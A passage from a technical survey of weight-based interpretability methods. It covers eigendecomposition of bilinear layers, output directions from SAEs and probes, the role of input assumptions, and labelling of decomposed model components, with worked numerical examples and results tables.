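The same method works for layers with biases. Pearce and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input and treat the biases as one more column of weights.

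### A worked example

Take a single neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). It outputs (wᵀx)(vᵀx) = x₁x₂, the product of its two inputs. The matrices are

wvᵀ = [0 1; 0 0]

Q = [0 ½; ½ 0]

Q has the eigenvalue +0.5 with the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and the eigenvalue −0.5 with the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The formula therefore says that

x₁x₂ = 0.5 · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 1), the neuron outputs 3.

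| Eigenvector | Projection of (3, 1) | Squared | Times the eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 4/√2 | 8 | +4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 2/√2 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | | | 3 |

The first eigenvector responds most when the inputs have the same sign, and the second when they have opposite signs. Neither matches w or v, which each respond to only one input.

Many other weights would give the same result, such as w = (2, 0) with v = (0, ½), or the original w and v swapped. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when the symmetric versions of their tensors are equal. An eigendecomposition therefore depends on what the layer computes, not on how the computation is divided among neurons.

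### An exact sum can still have the wrong parts

The eigenvectors are not the only exact way to split the output. For the same neuron,

x₁x₂ = ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)²

is also true for every input. Eigendecomposition rules this version out because its two directions, (2, ½) and (2, −½), aren't perpendicular. As with singular value decomposition, requiring perpendicular directions leaves only one possible result if all the eigenvalues differ.

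That result depends on the scale of the inputs. If we double the first input and halve the weight applied to it, the layer's output stays the same, but the eigenvectors now correspond to 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Although the method uses no dataset, it relies on the scale of the coordinates being meaningful.

Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to represent a single concept. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, overlapping features can't each have their own. The researchers expect this to cause the most trouble when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest that applying dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, to the tensor itself might relax the requirement.

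### When nobody has chosen an output direction

If the analyst has no obvious choice of u, a higher-order singular value decomposition can find output directions from the tensor. It flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs. A layer with ten outputs and 512 inputs would give a matrix with 10 rows and 262,144 columns. Ordinary singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into terms, each with an output direction, a singular value and a list of weights, one for each input pair. Folding each list into a square gives an interaction matrix, and the analyst can find its eigenvectors as before.

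For example, a layer might have two outputs, 3x₁x₂ and 4x₁x₂. Flattening their interaction matrices gives the rows (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the decomposition has only one term. Its output direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its interaction matrix is proportional to the Q in the worked example. The decomposition therefore identifies the computation that the two outputs share without using any input data.

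Pearce and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe. For this network, the results were no easier to understand than the results of analyzing one digit at a time, though they expect the method to become more useful, and more computationally demanding, as the number of classes grows.

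### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

The main tests use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The networks have an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an unembedding matrix. Each class has its own row of the unembedding matrix, so the output directions are already in the weights. Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for each class and used the embedding matrix to turn them into images.

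For most digits, the top positive eigenvector looked like a characteristic stroke or a typical example of the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive but generally matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for this digit were far from zero. For clothing, the top eigenvectors mostly detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

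These images need careful reading because the formula squares each projection. An input that matches either the positive or the negative regions of an eigenvector produces a large response, but an input that matches both produces a small one because the matches cancel before squaring. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to three images of 4s. They think the top negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels this response. Someone who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would misunderstand what raises the score for a 1.

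### Similar results in separately trained networks

Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared their top eigenvectors. The average cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and was generally higher for larger networks. Unlike VPD, eigendecomposition gives the same pieces every time it is run on the same network, so this similarity measures how consistently training produces the same computation.

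Agreement between networks of different sizes was lower. Pearce and colleagues earlier compared a network with 30 hidden dimensions to one with 300. The top eigenvectors had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, although some of the matched images still looked alike.

They also tested how many eigenvectors the classifier needs. Keeping only the ten with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, out of 300, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later paper reports a drop of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors. Choosing which eigenvectors to keep required only the eigenvalues, but showing that the other 290 hardly affect accuracy on real digits required labelled test images.

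### What noise during training changes

Some networks had top eigenvectors with large values at the edges of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the inputs during training largely removed these large edge values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, had little effect.

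In an earlier experiment by Pearce and colleagues, adding noise before every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the images even cleaner but lowered accuracy to what it was without noise or weight decay.

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear, because Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves. In the main text, they say that more noise leaves fewer large eigenvalues. In the appendix, they measure the effective number as the squared sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values divided by the sum of their squares, and find that noise increases it while weight decay reduces it. The appendix is more reliable because it reports a measurement.

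An analyst can find the edge patches without any images, which is an advantage over testing, but has to know that the digits sit in the middle of the image to recognise the patches as a fault. If the analyst knew nothing about a network's inputs, the same eigenvectors would not look suspicious.

| Result | What it required after training |
|---|---|
| Eigenvectors and eigenvalues for each class | Weights |
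| Pictures of the eigenvectors | Weights, including the embedding |
| Shared output directions from the higher-order decomposition | Weights |
| Similarity between networks | The weights of each network |
| Patches at the edge of the image | Weights to find them, knowledge of the data to call them a fault |
| Inputs that an eigenvector responds to most | Images |
| Accuracy with few eigenvectors or with noise | Labelled test images |

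### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Pictures that look like digits are encouraging, but people easily see meaning in such pictures, so a problem with a known answer is a better test. The researcher Stephen Casper had posed a public challenge of this kind. He labelled MNIST images according to a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels and asked others to work out the rule from the network.

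In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) used data to solve the challenge. They ran MNIST images through the network and plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer, which formed a V shape. They also generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and used a hint from the challenge, a picture of a 1. They found that the network gave one answer when an image resembled either this 1 or its negative, with light and dark swapped, and the other answer when it resembled neither. Their version of the rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers.

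Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network with biases on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue. The positive regions of its eigenvector showed the target 1, which could be seen without the training images or the hint. An image that resembles the target matches these regions, and one that resembles its negative matches the others, so the eigenvector computes the similarity that the rule depends on. Two eigenvectors with much smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

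However, this didn't solve the original challenge. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work on Casper's network, so they trained their own. They also already knew the answer, which makes it easier to decide which eigenvector represents the real rule and which reflect overfitting.

The rule also happens to suit the method. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn express it in terms of a number z, which is the dot product of the image with a fixed template. The network gives the first answer unless z lies between −17,305 and −7,762. That is the same as asking whether

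(z + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

The left side is one squared projection with an offset, so a bilinear layer with biases can compute it using a single eigenvector. The test shows that the method finds a simple quadratic rule when the network has learned one. A rule that needed many overlapping quadratic terms would be a harder test.

### More than one layer

The formula covers one bilinear layer. If a second bilinear layer follows, its output is quadratic in the first layer's output and so contains products of up to four inputs. With L layers, the products can contain up to 2^L inputs.

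Pearce and colleagues extend the method to multiple layers by working backwards. They decompose the last layer for a chosen class, then use each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer before. This remains exact, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions, two layers give up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per class, and three would give up to 27 million. Pearce and colleagues consider this a theoretical tool that is unlikely to help with large models.

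Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the explosion by finding a small set of important directions at each point between layers, taking the whole network into account. Their algorithm also uses only weights. They tested it on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs, and could discard about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy. The joint analysis gave between 2 and 13 important dimensions at each point, compared with between 83 and 229 when each matrix was decomposed separately. They could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits because the first two layers were almost linear. A network with stronger interactions in its early layers would be harder to interpret.

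### Few deployed models use bilinear layers

All these results depend on the network having no nonlinearity besides multiplication. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that this approach imposes the required structure on a network, and calls interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensors. Most current language models use SwiGLU layers, which pass one of the two vectors through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying:

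SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

That one function breaks the identity. In transformers, standard attention is another obstacle because it has its own nonlinearity. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also replace attention with a bilinear version, and they call the restriction to suitable architectures their primary limitation. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies interaction matrices to arithmetic tasks and likewise doesn't propose bilinear layers as a general replacement.

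The case for using bilinear layers depends on how little performance they give up. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained transformers of equal size to fill gaps in web text. The bilinear version reached a log-perplexity of 1.648 (lower is better), which was better than an ordinary ReLU layer's 1.677 and close to SwiGLU's 1.636. Later comparisons used smaller models. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) tested small networks on images and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models. Pearce and colleagues also used TinyStories, comparing models once with equal data and once with equal training time.

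| Test | Bilinear | ReLU in place of Swish | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, log-perplexity (Shazeer) | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| TinyStories, loss with equal data (Pearce and colleagues) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| TinyStories, loss with equal time (Pearce and colleagues) | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| TinyStories, loss (Abohwo and Mosen) | 1.907 | 1.902 | 1.904 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy (Abohwo and Mosen) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.8% |

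The differences on text are small, and bilinear layers partly make up for them by being faster to compute. The gap on images is larger. Dooms and colleagues also found a gap on the house numbers, where bilinear networks of one to four layers scored 83.8% to 86.5% and ReLU networks scored 85.7% to 88.0%.

In the largest recent comparison, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters. Switching between SwiGLU and bilinear layers made almost no difference. When the attention was bilinear too, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although Riggs puts the true effect anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. The bilinear variants did much worse in smaller models, which Riggs suspects was because the training settings had been tuned for standard attention at that size. All of these models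 are far smaller than leading models, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

Abohwo and Mosen tested a layer with a mild nonlinearity that trains better than a bilinear one, with a loss of 0.083 on MNIST compared with 0.143. They computed eigenvectors from its weights as if the nonlinearity weren't there, and the most important ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But the sum over eigenvectors no longer equals the layer's output exactly. If a neuron's two factors are 1 and 4, a bilinear layer outputs 4, while theirs shrinks the second factor and outputs about 1.33. The eigenvectors may still be informative, but measuring how far the true output departs from the formula requires inputs.

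### Converting an existing model

Swish has an adjustable number β that makes a gradual conversion possible:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

At β = 1, x · sigmoid(βx) is the activation function that many current models use. At β = 0, it becomes x/2 because the sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so the layer is bilinear apart from a constant factor. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama-1.1B, already trained on 3 trillion tokens, and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text. They then trained it on another 280 million tokens.

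After the same extra training, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its nonlinearity. In an earlier experiment, Pearce and colleagues found that the gap was still closing after 500 million tokens. They also found that setting β to zero immediately worked as well as lowering it gradually. The conversion ran on one GPU.

Converting a model to bilinear layers makes eigendecomposition available for models not designed for it, but the conversion needs hundreds of millions of tokens. It also changes the model being studied, and a similar loss doesn't imply similar computations. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion could alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. They recommend using the bilinear model as well as studying it, since an analysis of its weights may not apply to the original.

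## What does bilinear analysis still take from data?

For a bilinear layer and a chosen output direction, the eigenvectors can be computed from the weights alone, but ranking them by eigenvalue requires an assumption about input sizes. In deep networks, researchers must first find output directions worth explaining, and so far they have usually done this by running the network on a dataset.

### What a large eigenvalue means

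Suppose a layer has the interaction matrix Q = [2 0; 0 −1], so its output in the chosen direction is 2x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 2 and −1. Keeping only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue leaves the term 2x₁².

If the inputs average zero, with a variance of 0.01 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, the first term contributes 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 on average and the second contributes −1 × 4 = −4. The second term is now much larger in magnitude, so an analyst who kept only the first has discarded nearly all of the output. Ranking by eigenvalue reflects typical contributions only if inputs tend to be equally large in every direction.

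Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make this assumption explicit in a method for measuring how similar two bilinear networks are. For two outputs with interaction matrices P and Q, their formula reduces to

average of (xᵀPx)(xᵀQx) = 2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right side contains only weights, and nobody needs a dataset to compute it. But the equation holds for a particular distribution, in which each coordinate of x varies independently and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

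Dividing this average by the sizes of the two outputs gives a similarity score, which is 1 when the outputs are proportional. In the example, the score measures how similar each term alone is to the whole output, assuming the inputs are normally distributed.

| Variances of x₁ and x₂ | Keeping only 2x₁² | Keeping only −x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 and 4 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

Treating all directions equally can also be useful, because the score then reflects parts of a network that ordinary inputs never reach. The right choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write that an explanation's faithfulness "is relative to a data distribution", and they allow analysts to measure errors on naturally occurring inputs alone.

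### Different coordinates give different components

We can describe the same inputs in new coordinates z, where x = Az and A is an invertible matrix. The output becomes

xᵀQx = zᵀ(AᵀQA)z

so the interaction matrix is now AᵀQA. If A = [0.1 0; 0 2], which has the standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ on its diagonal, then AᵀQA = [0.02 0; 0 −4]. The eigenvalues now equal the average contributions. This works in general if A makes the new coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1. The analyst needs only a table of the inputs' variances and correlations to find such an A, but that table comes from data.

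Changing coordinates can also change what the terms measure. With A = [1 1; 0 1], the interaction matrix becomes [2 2; 2 1], whose eigenvalues are about 3.56 and −0.56. Written in the original inputs, the new decomposition is

2x₁² − x₂² ≈ 3.56(0.79x₁ − 0.17x₂)² − 0.56(−0.62x₁ + 1.40x₂)²

This is the same function, but both terms now mix the two inputs.

These changes preserve only the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues (Sylvester's law of inertia). The example always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but they can have any size. So a claim that an output depends on exactly two eigenvectors holds in all coordinates, but whether it has two large eigenvalues and 510 small ones depends on the coordinates.

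For an image classifier, it seems natural to measure every pixel on the same scale. Inside a network, the coordinates are more arbitrary. Suppose a matrix M produces the layer's input x. If we replace M with A⁻¹M and the layer's two matrices W and V with WA and VA, then A and A⁻¹ cancel, and the network's output stays the same on every input. But the layer's interaction matrix Q becomes AᵀQA, so two networks that compute the same function can have interaction matrices with different eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

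Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this ambiguity matters only for methods that analyse layers individually, such as eigendecomposition. They argue that a network's fixed input and output coordinates, together with a residual stream, can determine the hidden coordinates. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, so all the layers must use the same coordinates for it. But in a language model, the embedding that starts this stream is also a learned matrix. Unless something else prevents it, we could change the coordinates of the whole stream by adjusting every matrix that writes to it or reads from it.

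Biases involve a similar choice. Appending a constant 10 to the input instead of 1, and dividing the bias weights by 10, would leave the layer's output unchanged but generally change the eigenvectors.

### How far normalisation justifies the ranking

Many transformers normalise each vector before it enters a layer. RMS normalisation, a common version, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates, so a normalised vector with 512 coordinates always has a squared length of 512.

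This gives a good reason to use ordinary lengths and angles. Stretching the residual stream in one direction would change the vectors' lengths, so the normalisation would give different results and the network would no longer compute the same function. Rotating the stream wouldn't cause this problem. It would leave the eigenvalues unchanged and rotate the eigenvectors, so the components would stay essentially the same.

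RMS normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The analyst should merge these numbers into W and V before computing eigenvectors, because otherwise the eigenvectors refer to the vectors after this scaling.

But normalisation fixes only the length of a vector, not how that length is spread over directions. With 512 coordinates, the average squared projections onto any full set of perpendicular directions add up to 512. One direction could still have an average of 4 and another 0.01, as in the example above. Normalisation therefore supports using the ordinary inner product to define eigenvectors, but it doesn't make eigenvalues a measure of typical importance.

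Eigenvalues have an exact meaning without data. For inputs of a given length, a term contributes most when the input points along its eigenvector, and that maximum is the eigenvalue times the squared length. Ranking terms by absolute eigenvalue therefore ranks them by their largest possible contribution, whether or not any real input comes close to producing it.

Some of the bilinear networks discussed here lack this kind of normalisation. Pearce and colleagues left it out of the models in their first paper. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average length during training and then merged that number into the weights, so it doesn't change with each input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' language model divides the final vectors of a text by a number computed from the text's first token. This keeps the rest of the model polynomial but doesn't fix the length of every vector that enters a layer.

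### Ordinary layers require a stronger assumption

Eigendecomposition relies more heavily on an assumption about inputs when the network isn't bilinear. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) replace ordinary layers with the linear or quadratic functions that fit them best. The best fit depends on the inputs, so they assume normally distributed inputs with a given mean and covariance matrix. They choose this distribution because it assumes as little as possible beyond those statistics.

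A single ReLU shows how the result depends on this choice. If its input x has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best quadratic approximation is

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.2σ + 0.5x + (0.2/σ)x²

Making the inputs ten times larger makes the coefficient of x² ten times smaller, so the input distribution changes Q itself. In a truly bilinear layer, by contrast, Q is the same for all inputs, and the distribution affects only which terms matter most.

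Belrose and Rigg took the means and correlations of each digit class from MNIST. Calculating the quadratic approximations exactly took too much computation, so they fitted them to standard normal inputs and then trained them further on artificial samples that matched those statistics. The approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the networks' outputs.

The simpler linear approximations also captured directions that the original network relied on. When Belrose and Rigg removed the approximation's four most important directions from the images, the ReLU network's accuracy fell below 50%. So a few summary statistics can be enough for a useful weight-based analysis, at least on images this simple.

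### Where output directions come from

The analyst needs an output direction before starting the eigendecomposition. There are infinitely many possible directions, each with its own interaction matrix, and researchers have drawn them from several sources.

| Source of the output directions | What it requires after training | Networks where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Weights | Image classifiers, one-layer language model |
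| Higher-order singular value decomposition | Weights | Digit classifier |
| Weights of later layers | Weights | Image classifiers with two or three layers |
| Linear probe | Labelled inputs | Maze-solving agent |
| SAE | Recorded activations | Language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers |

Even when the unembedding supplies the output direction, the analyst may have to adjust it. Pearce and colleagues studied how a one-layer language model predicts the word "swim". With the unembedding direction for "swim", they mostly found grammatical patterns that would suit any verb, so they subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". The new direction still came entirely from the weights, but they had to know which verbs to compare with "swim".

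Using individual neurons as output directions also requires no data, but it reveals little. A neuron's matrix wvᵀ has rank one, so its symmetric version has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the network has learned. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, found this pattern in an agent that searches a maze for cheese.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a chosen concept in a network's activations, gave more informative directions. It was trained on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without cheese. Singular value decomposition of the probe's weights then gave output directions for the layer before the probe. The top direction accounted for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 directions to reach 90%.

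The agent's final layer needed no probe because each possible action has its own output direction. Keeping only the top eigenvector for each action preserved almost all of the agent's ability to solve mazes. A language model's unembedding similarly provides an output direction for each token. But these action and token directions reveal little about a layer in the middle of a deep network, whose output may mainly feed later layers.

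Higher-order singular value decomposition can find output directions for any layer, but these directions are all perpendicular, and there cannot be more of them than the layer's output has dimensions. This is a serious limit if a model stores many overlapping features. For deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues therefore use SAEs.

An SAE has an encoder direction for each feature. The feature's activation is roughly the dot product of this direction with the layer's output, so the encoder direction can serve as u. But training the SAE on different text, with a different dictionary size or for longer could produce a different u.

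### How few eigenvectors a language feature needs

Pearce and colleagues tested this approach on three language models with bilinear MLPs. They trained the smallest, which has 6 layers and 33 million parameters, on TinyStories. They trained the other two on web text; one has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million. In each model, they took the features of an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the layers and tried to predict each feature's activation from its largest eigenvectors alone.

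The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and was above 0.75 for most features with two. Since each feature has hundreds of eigenvectors available, these results suggest that understanding a feature may require understanding only a few directions.

However, a correlation of 0.75 means a rescaled prediction accounts for only about 56% of the variance. Pearce and colleagues also measured the correlation only on inputs where the feature was active. Their SAEs allow 30 active features at a time, and the smallest model's dictionary has 2,048 features, so an average feature there is active on about 1.5% of tokens. Correlations for inactive features were generally lower, which they attribute to noise.

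The result is therefore better evidence of how strongly a feature responds than of when it responds. Two eigenvectors might also predict a strong response on some inputs where the feature is inactive. The SAE keeps only the 30 strongest features, so whether one is active depends partly on the others, and the interaction matrix for a single feature doesn't capture this.

The choice of SAE also made a large difference. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before, and predicted their features from two eigenvectors.

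| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The last column measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. The five SAEs are quite similar on this measure and in reconstruction error. Yet the correlation more than triples across them, with the same language model weights throughout.

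One encouraging explanation is that a better-trained SAE finds directions closer to those the layer computes, and that these need few eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suspect a hidden transition as training nears convergence. But the results show that a layer can look simple or complicated depending on which output directions are used. Even the longest-trained SAE had a lower mean correlation than the main results. Its dictionary was four times as large relative to the layer's width, which might explain the gap.

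### The "not good" circuit

Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It is in layer 4 of the TinyStories model and helps predict the word after a negation. If a story makes "bad" seem likely but the next word is "not", "good" becomes a better guess for the word after "not".

An SAE trained on the layer's outputs contains two features, numbers 1882 and 1179, that respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other promotes negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad features. Their writing directions are almost exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

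The analysis of the not-good feature computes Q from that feature's encoder direction and takes input directions from another SAE, trained on the layer's inputs. For two input features with directions f and g, fᵀQg measures how strongly they act together, and fᵀQf measures the effect of the first alone.

The strongest interactions resemble a logical AND. Features that promote negative words interact strongly with features that detect negation, but each has a negligible effect alone. A feature that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction.

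Two eigenvalues of Q stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. An idealised version of the circuit shows why they are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Let s be the direction for expecting a negative word and n the direction for negation, and suppose that s and n are perpendicular unit vectors. If the two eigenvectors are (s + n)/√2 and (s − n)/√2, they give the following contributions.

| Input | Eigenvalue 0.62 | Eigenvalue −0.66 | Total |
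|---|---|---|---|
| s: a negative word seems likely | +0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| n: negation | +0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| s + n: both | +1.24 | 0 | +1.24 |
| −s + n: negation when a positive word seems likely | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Either s or n alone produces almost no output because the two terms cancel. Together, they activate the not-good feature. In the last row, the output points the opposite way, which should activate the not-bad feature.

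In the real model, the two eigenvectors predicted the not-good feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 when the feature was active, and 0.76 when its activation was large. They therefore capture a substantial part of the computation, but not all of it.

| Step | What Pearce and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Finding the output direction | An SAE trained on recorded activations |
| Computing Q, its eigenvalues and its eigenvectors | The layer's weights and the output direction |
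| Finding the input features | An SAE trained on the layer's inputs |
| Computing the interactions between input features | The layer's weights and both sets of SAE directions |
| Naming the features | Text on which they are most active |
| Comparing the eigenvectors with "good" and "bad" | Unembedding weights |
| Comparing the eigenvectors with "not" | The model's activations for that single word |
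| Measuring the correlations | Text on which the not-good feature is active |

The interaction between sentiment and negation comes from the weights, so it isn't just a correlation in the text. But Pearce and colleagues needed about 150 million tokens to train an SAE and find the features. An analyst without text could try using the difference between the unembedding directions for "good" and "bad" as the output direction. Pearce and colleagues found that this difference lines up with the sentiment features on the input side, but they don't report using it to find the circuit.

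### Taking directions from later layers

The weights of later layers show which of a layer's outputs the network uses, so they could in principle replace an SAE. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with two bilinear layers, using the second layer's eigenvectors as output directions for the first.

Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the first-layer patterns behind the positive eigenvalue included sharp strokes specific to a 6, while those behind the negative one included vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that this helps the network reject other digits that resemble a 6, because these would match the vague shapes but not the sharp strokes.

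The method by Dooms and colleagues copes better with depth. It first works from the input to the output, rewriting each layer so that it preserves lengths and moving whatever remains into the next layer. It then works backwards from the output to find which directions between layers matter most to the network as a whole, and removes the least important ones.

The first step also removes differences that come only from stretching the hidden coordinates between two layers, except for a possible rotation. The method still makes an assumption about the pixels by giving them all equal weight, including those that hardly vary in real photographs. Dooms and colleagues can bound how much their truncation changes the network's combined weights, but not how much it changes the loss on real images. They are also working on including the dataset to capture the statistics of the inputs.

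Their method needs no SAE, but they tested it only on the house-number classifier. Language models are harder, partly because of attention. In the deeper models that Pearce and colleagues studied, only the MLPs are bilinear, so the weights alone aren't enough to trace a later layer's directions exactly back through the attention layers.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove this obstacle with bilinear attention. They compute the similarity between two networks one layer at a time, using a matrix G that records the inner products between the networks' hidden coordinates. G starts as the identity matrix, which treats all input coordinates as equally large and unrelated. Each layer's weights then update G, and the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries gives the networks' overall inner product.

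They applied the measure to 101 saved versions of a two-layer language model with attention layers but no MLPs, and found sharp transitions during training that other measures blurred. The measure can show that a model has changed and for which outputs, but it doesn't divide the model into parts. They acknowledge that tracing a change to particular components needs more work.

Apparently no one has published a demonstration that the weights of later layers can replace SAEs in a deep language model. Few people have worked on the problem. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only three substantive works on interpretability in its field. Some design choices are also still obstacles. The 500-million-parameter models in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* normalise the vectors that attention compares, and Riggs acknowledges that this step falls outside the algebra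 that would let someone analyse the whole model from its weights.

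## Can the components be interpreted without looking at inputs?

A decomposition produces lists of numbers, such as the directions a subcomponent reads from and writes to, and someone still has to work out what each piece does. Near a network's input and output, where the numbers correspond to pixels or words, the weights can partly show this. For pieces in the middle, researchers have mostly relied on example inputs, even when they found the pieces without using any inputs.

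### Labels from example passages

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures of whether a VPD subcomponent is active, and both need an input. One is its causal importance, which reflects its effect on the model's final output. The other is its activation, ‖u‖ · vᵀa, where a is the vector that enters the matrix. A subcomponent can have a large activation and no causal importance if later layers suppress its effect.

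To label the subcomponents, they ran the model on its training text. For each subcomponent, they collected up to 30 random passages, each made up of a token where its causal importance was above 0.1 and up to 20 tokens on either side. They also recorded which tokens the subcomponent was active on and what the model predicted next. They gave this material to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a label of about eight words.

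Some labels are incomplete. Two query subcomponents in the second layer are mostly active just after the first token of a text, but their labels don't mention this. Bushnaq and colleagues also labelled only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the others were active too rarely to label reliably. A mechanism that ordinary text hardly uses would therefore have no label, even if VPD had isolated it correctly.

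The choice of text also affects how easy the components are to interpret. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labelled examples for the parts of many models, covers a transformer that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code while keeping most of its weights at zero. Existing Python datasets contained comments and variable names with words the model had never seen in training, and the passages that activated its neurons most strongly made little sense. Replacing the unfamiliar words made the examples easier to interpret, although the model hadn't changed.

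Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, the same kind of odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used, to test how coherent VPD's subcomponents are. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

This result depends on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, since VPD scored much worse when they were included. The cutoff seems reasonable because the subcomponents below it contribute little to the model's text prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the subcomponents with zero importance, the model's loss was 2.94, and raising the cutoff to 0.1 only increased it to 2.95.

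Intruder detection measures whether the passages resemble one another. The language model that picks the odd one out isn't given the label, so a subcomponent can score well even if its label is wrong. The result may also not carry over to larger models, because VPD's subcomponents scored no better than chance when Cao and colleagues decomposed a matrix from Gemma 2 2B.

### The missing sign

Attention layers seem better suited to weight-only interpretation, because their query and key subcomponents interact in a simple way. The query matrix turns the current word's vector x into a query, and the key matrix turns an earlier word's vector y into a key. Their dot product is the attention score, which determines how strongly the current word attends to the earlier one. A query subcomponent u_q v_qᵀ and a key subcomponent u_k v_kᵀ together contribute

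contribution to the score = (v_qᵀx) · (u_qᵀ R u_k) · (v_kᵀy)

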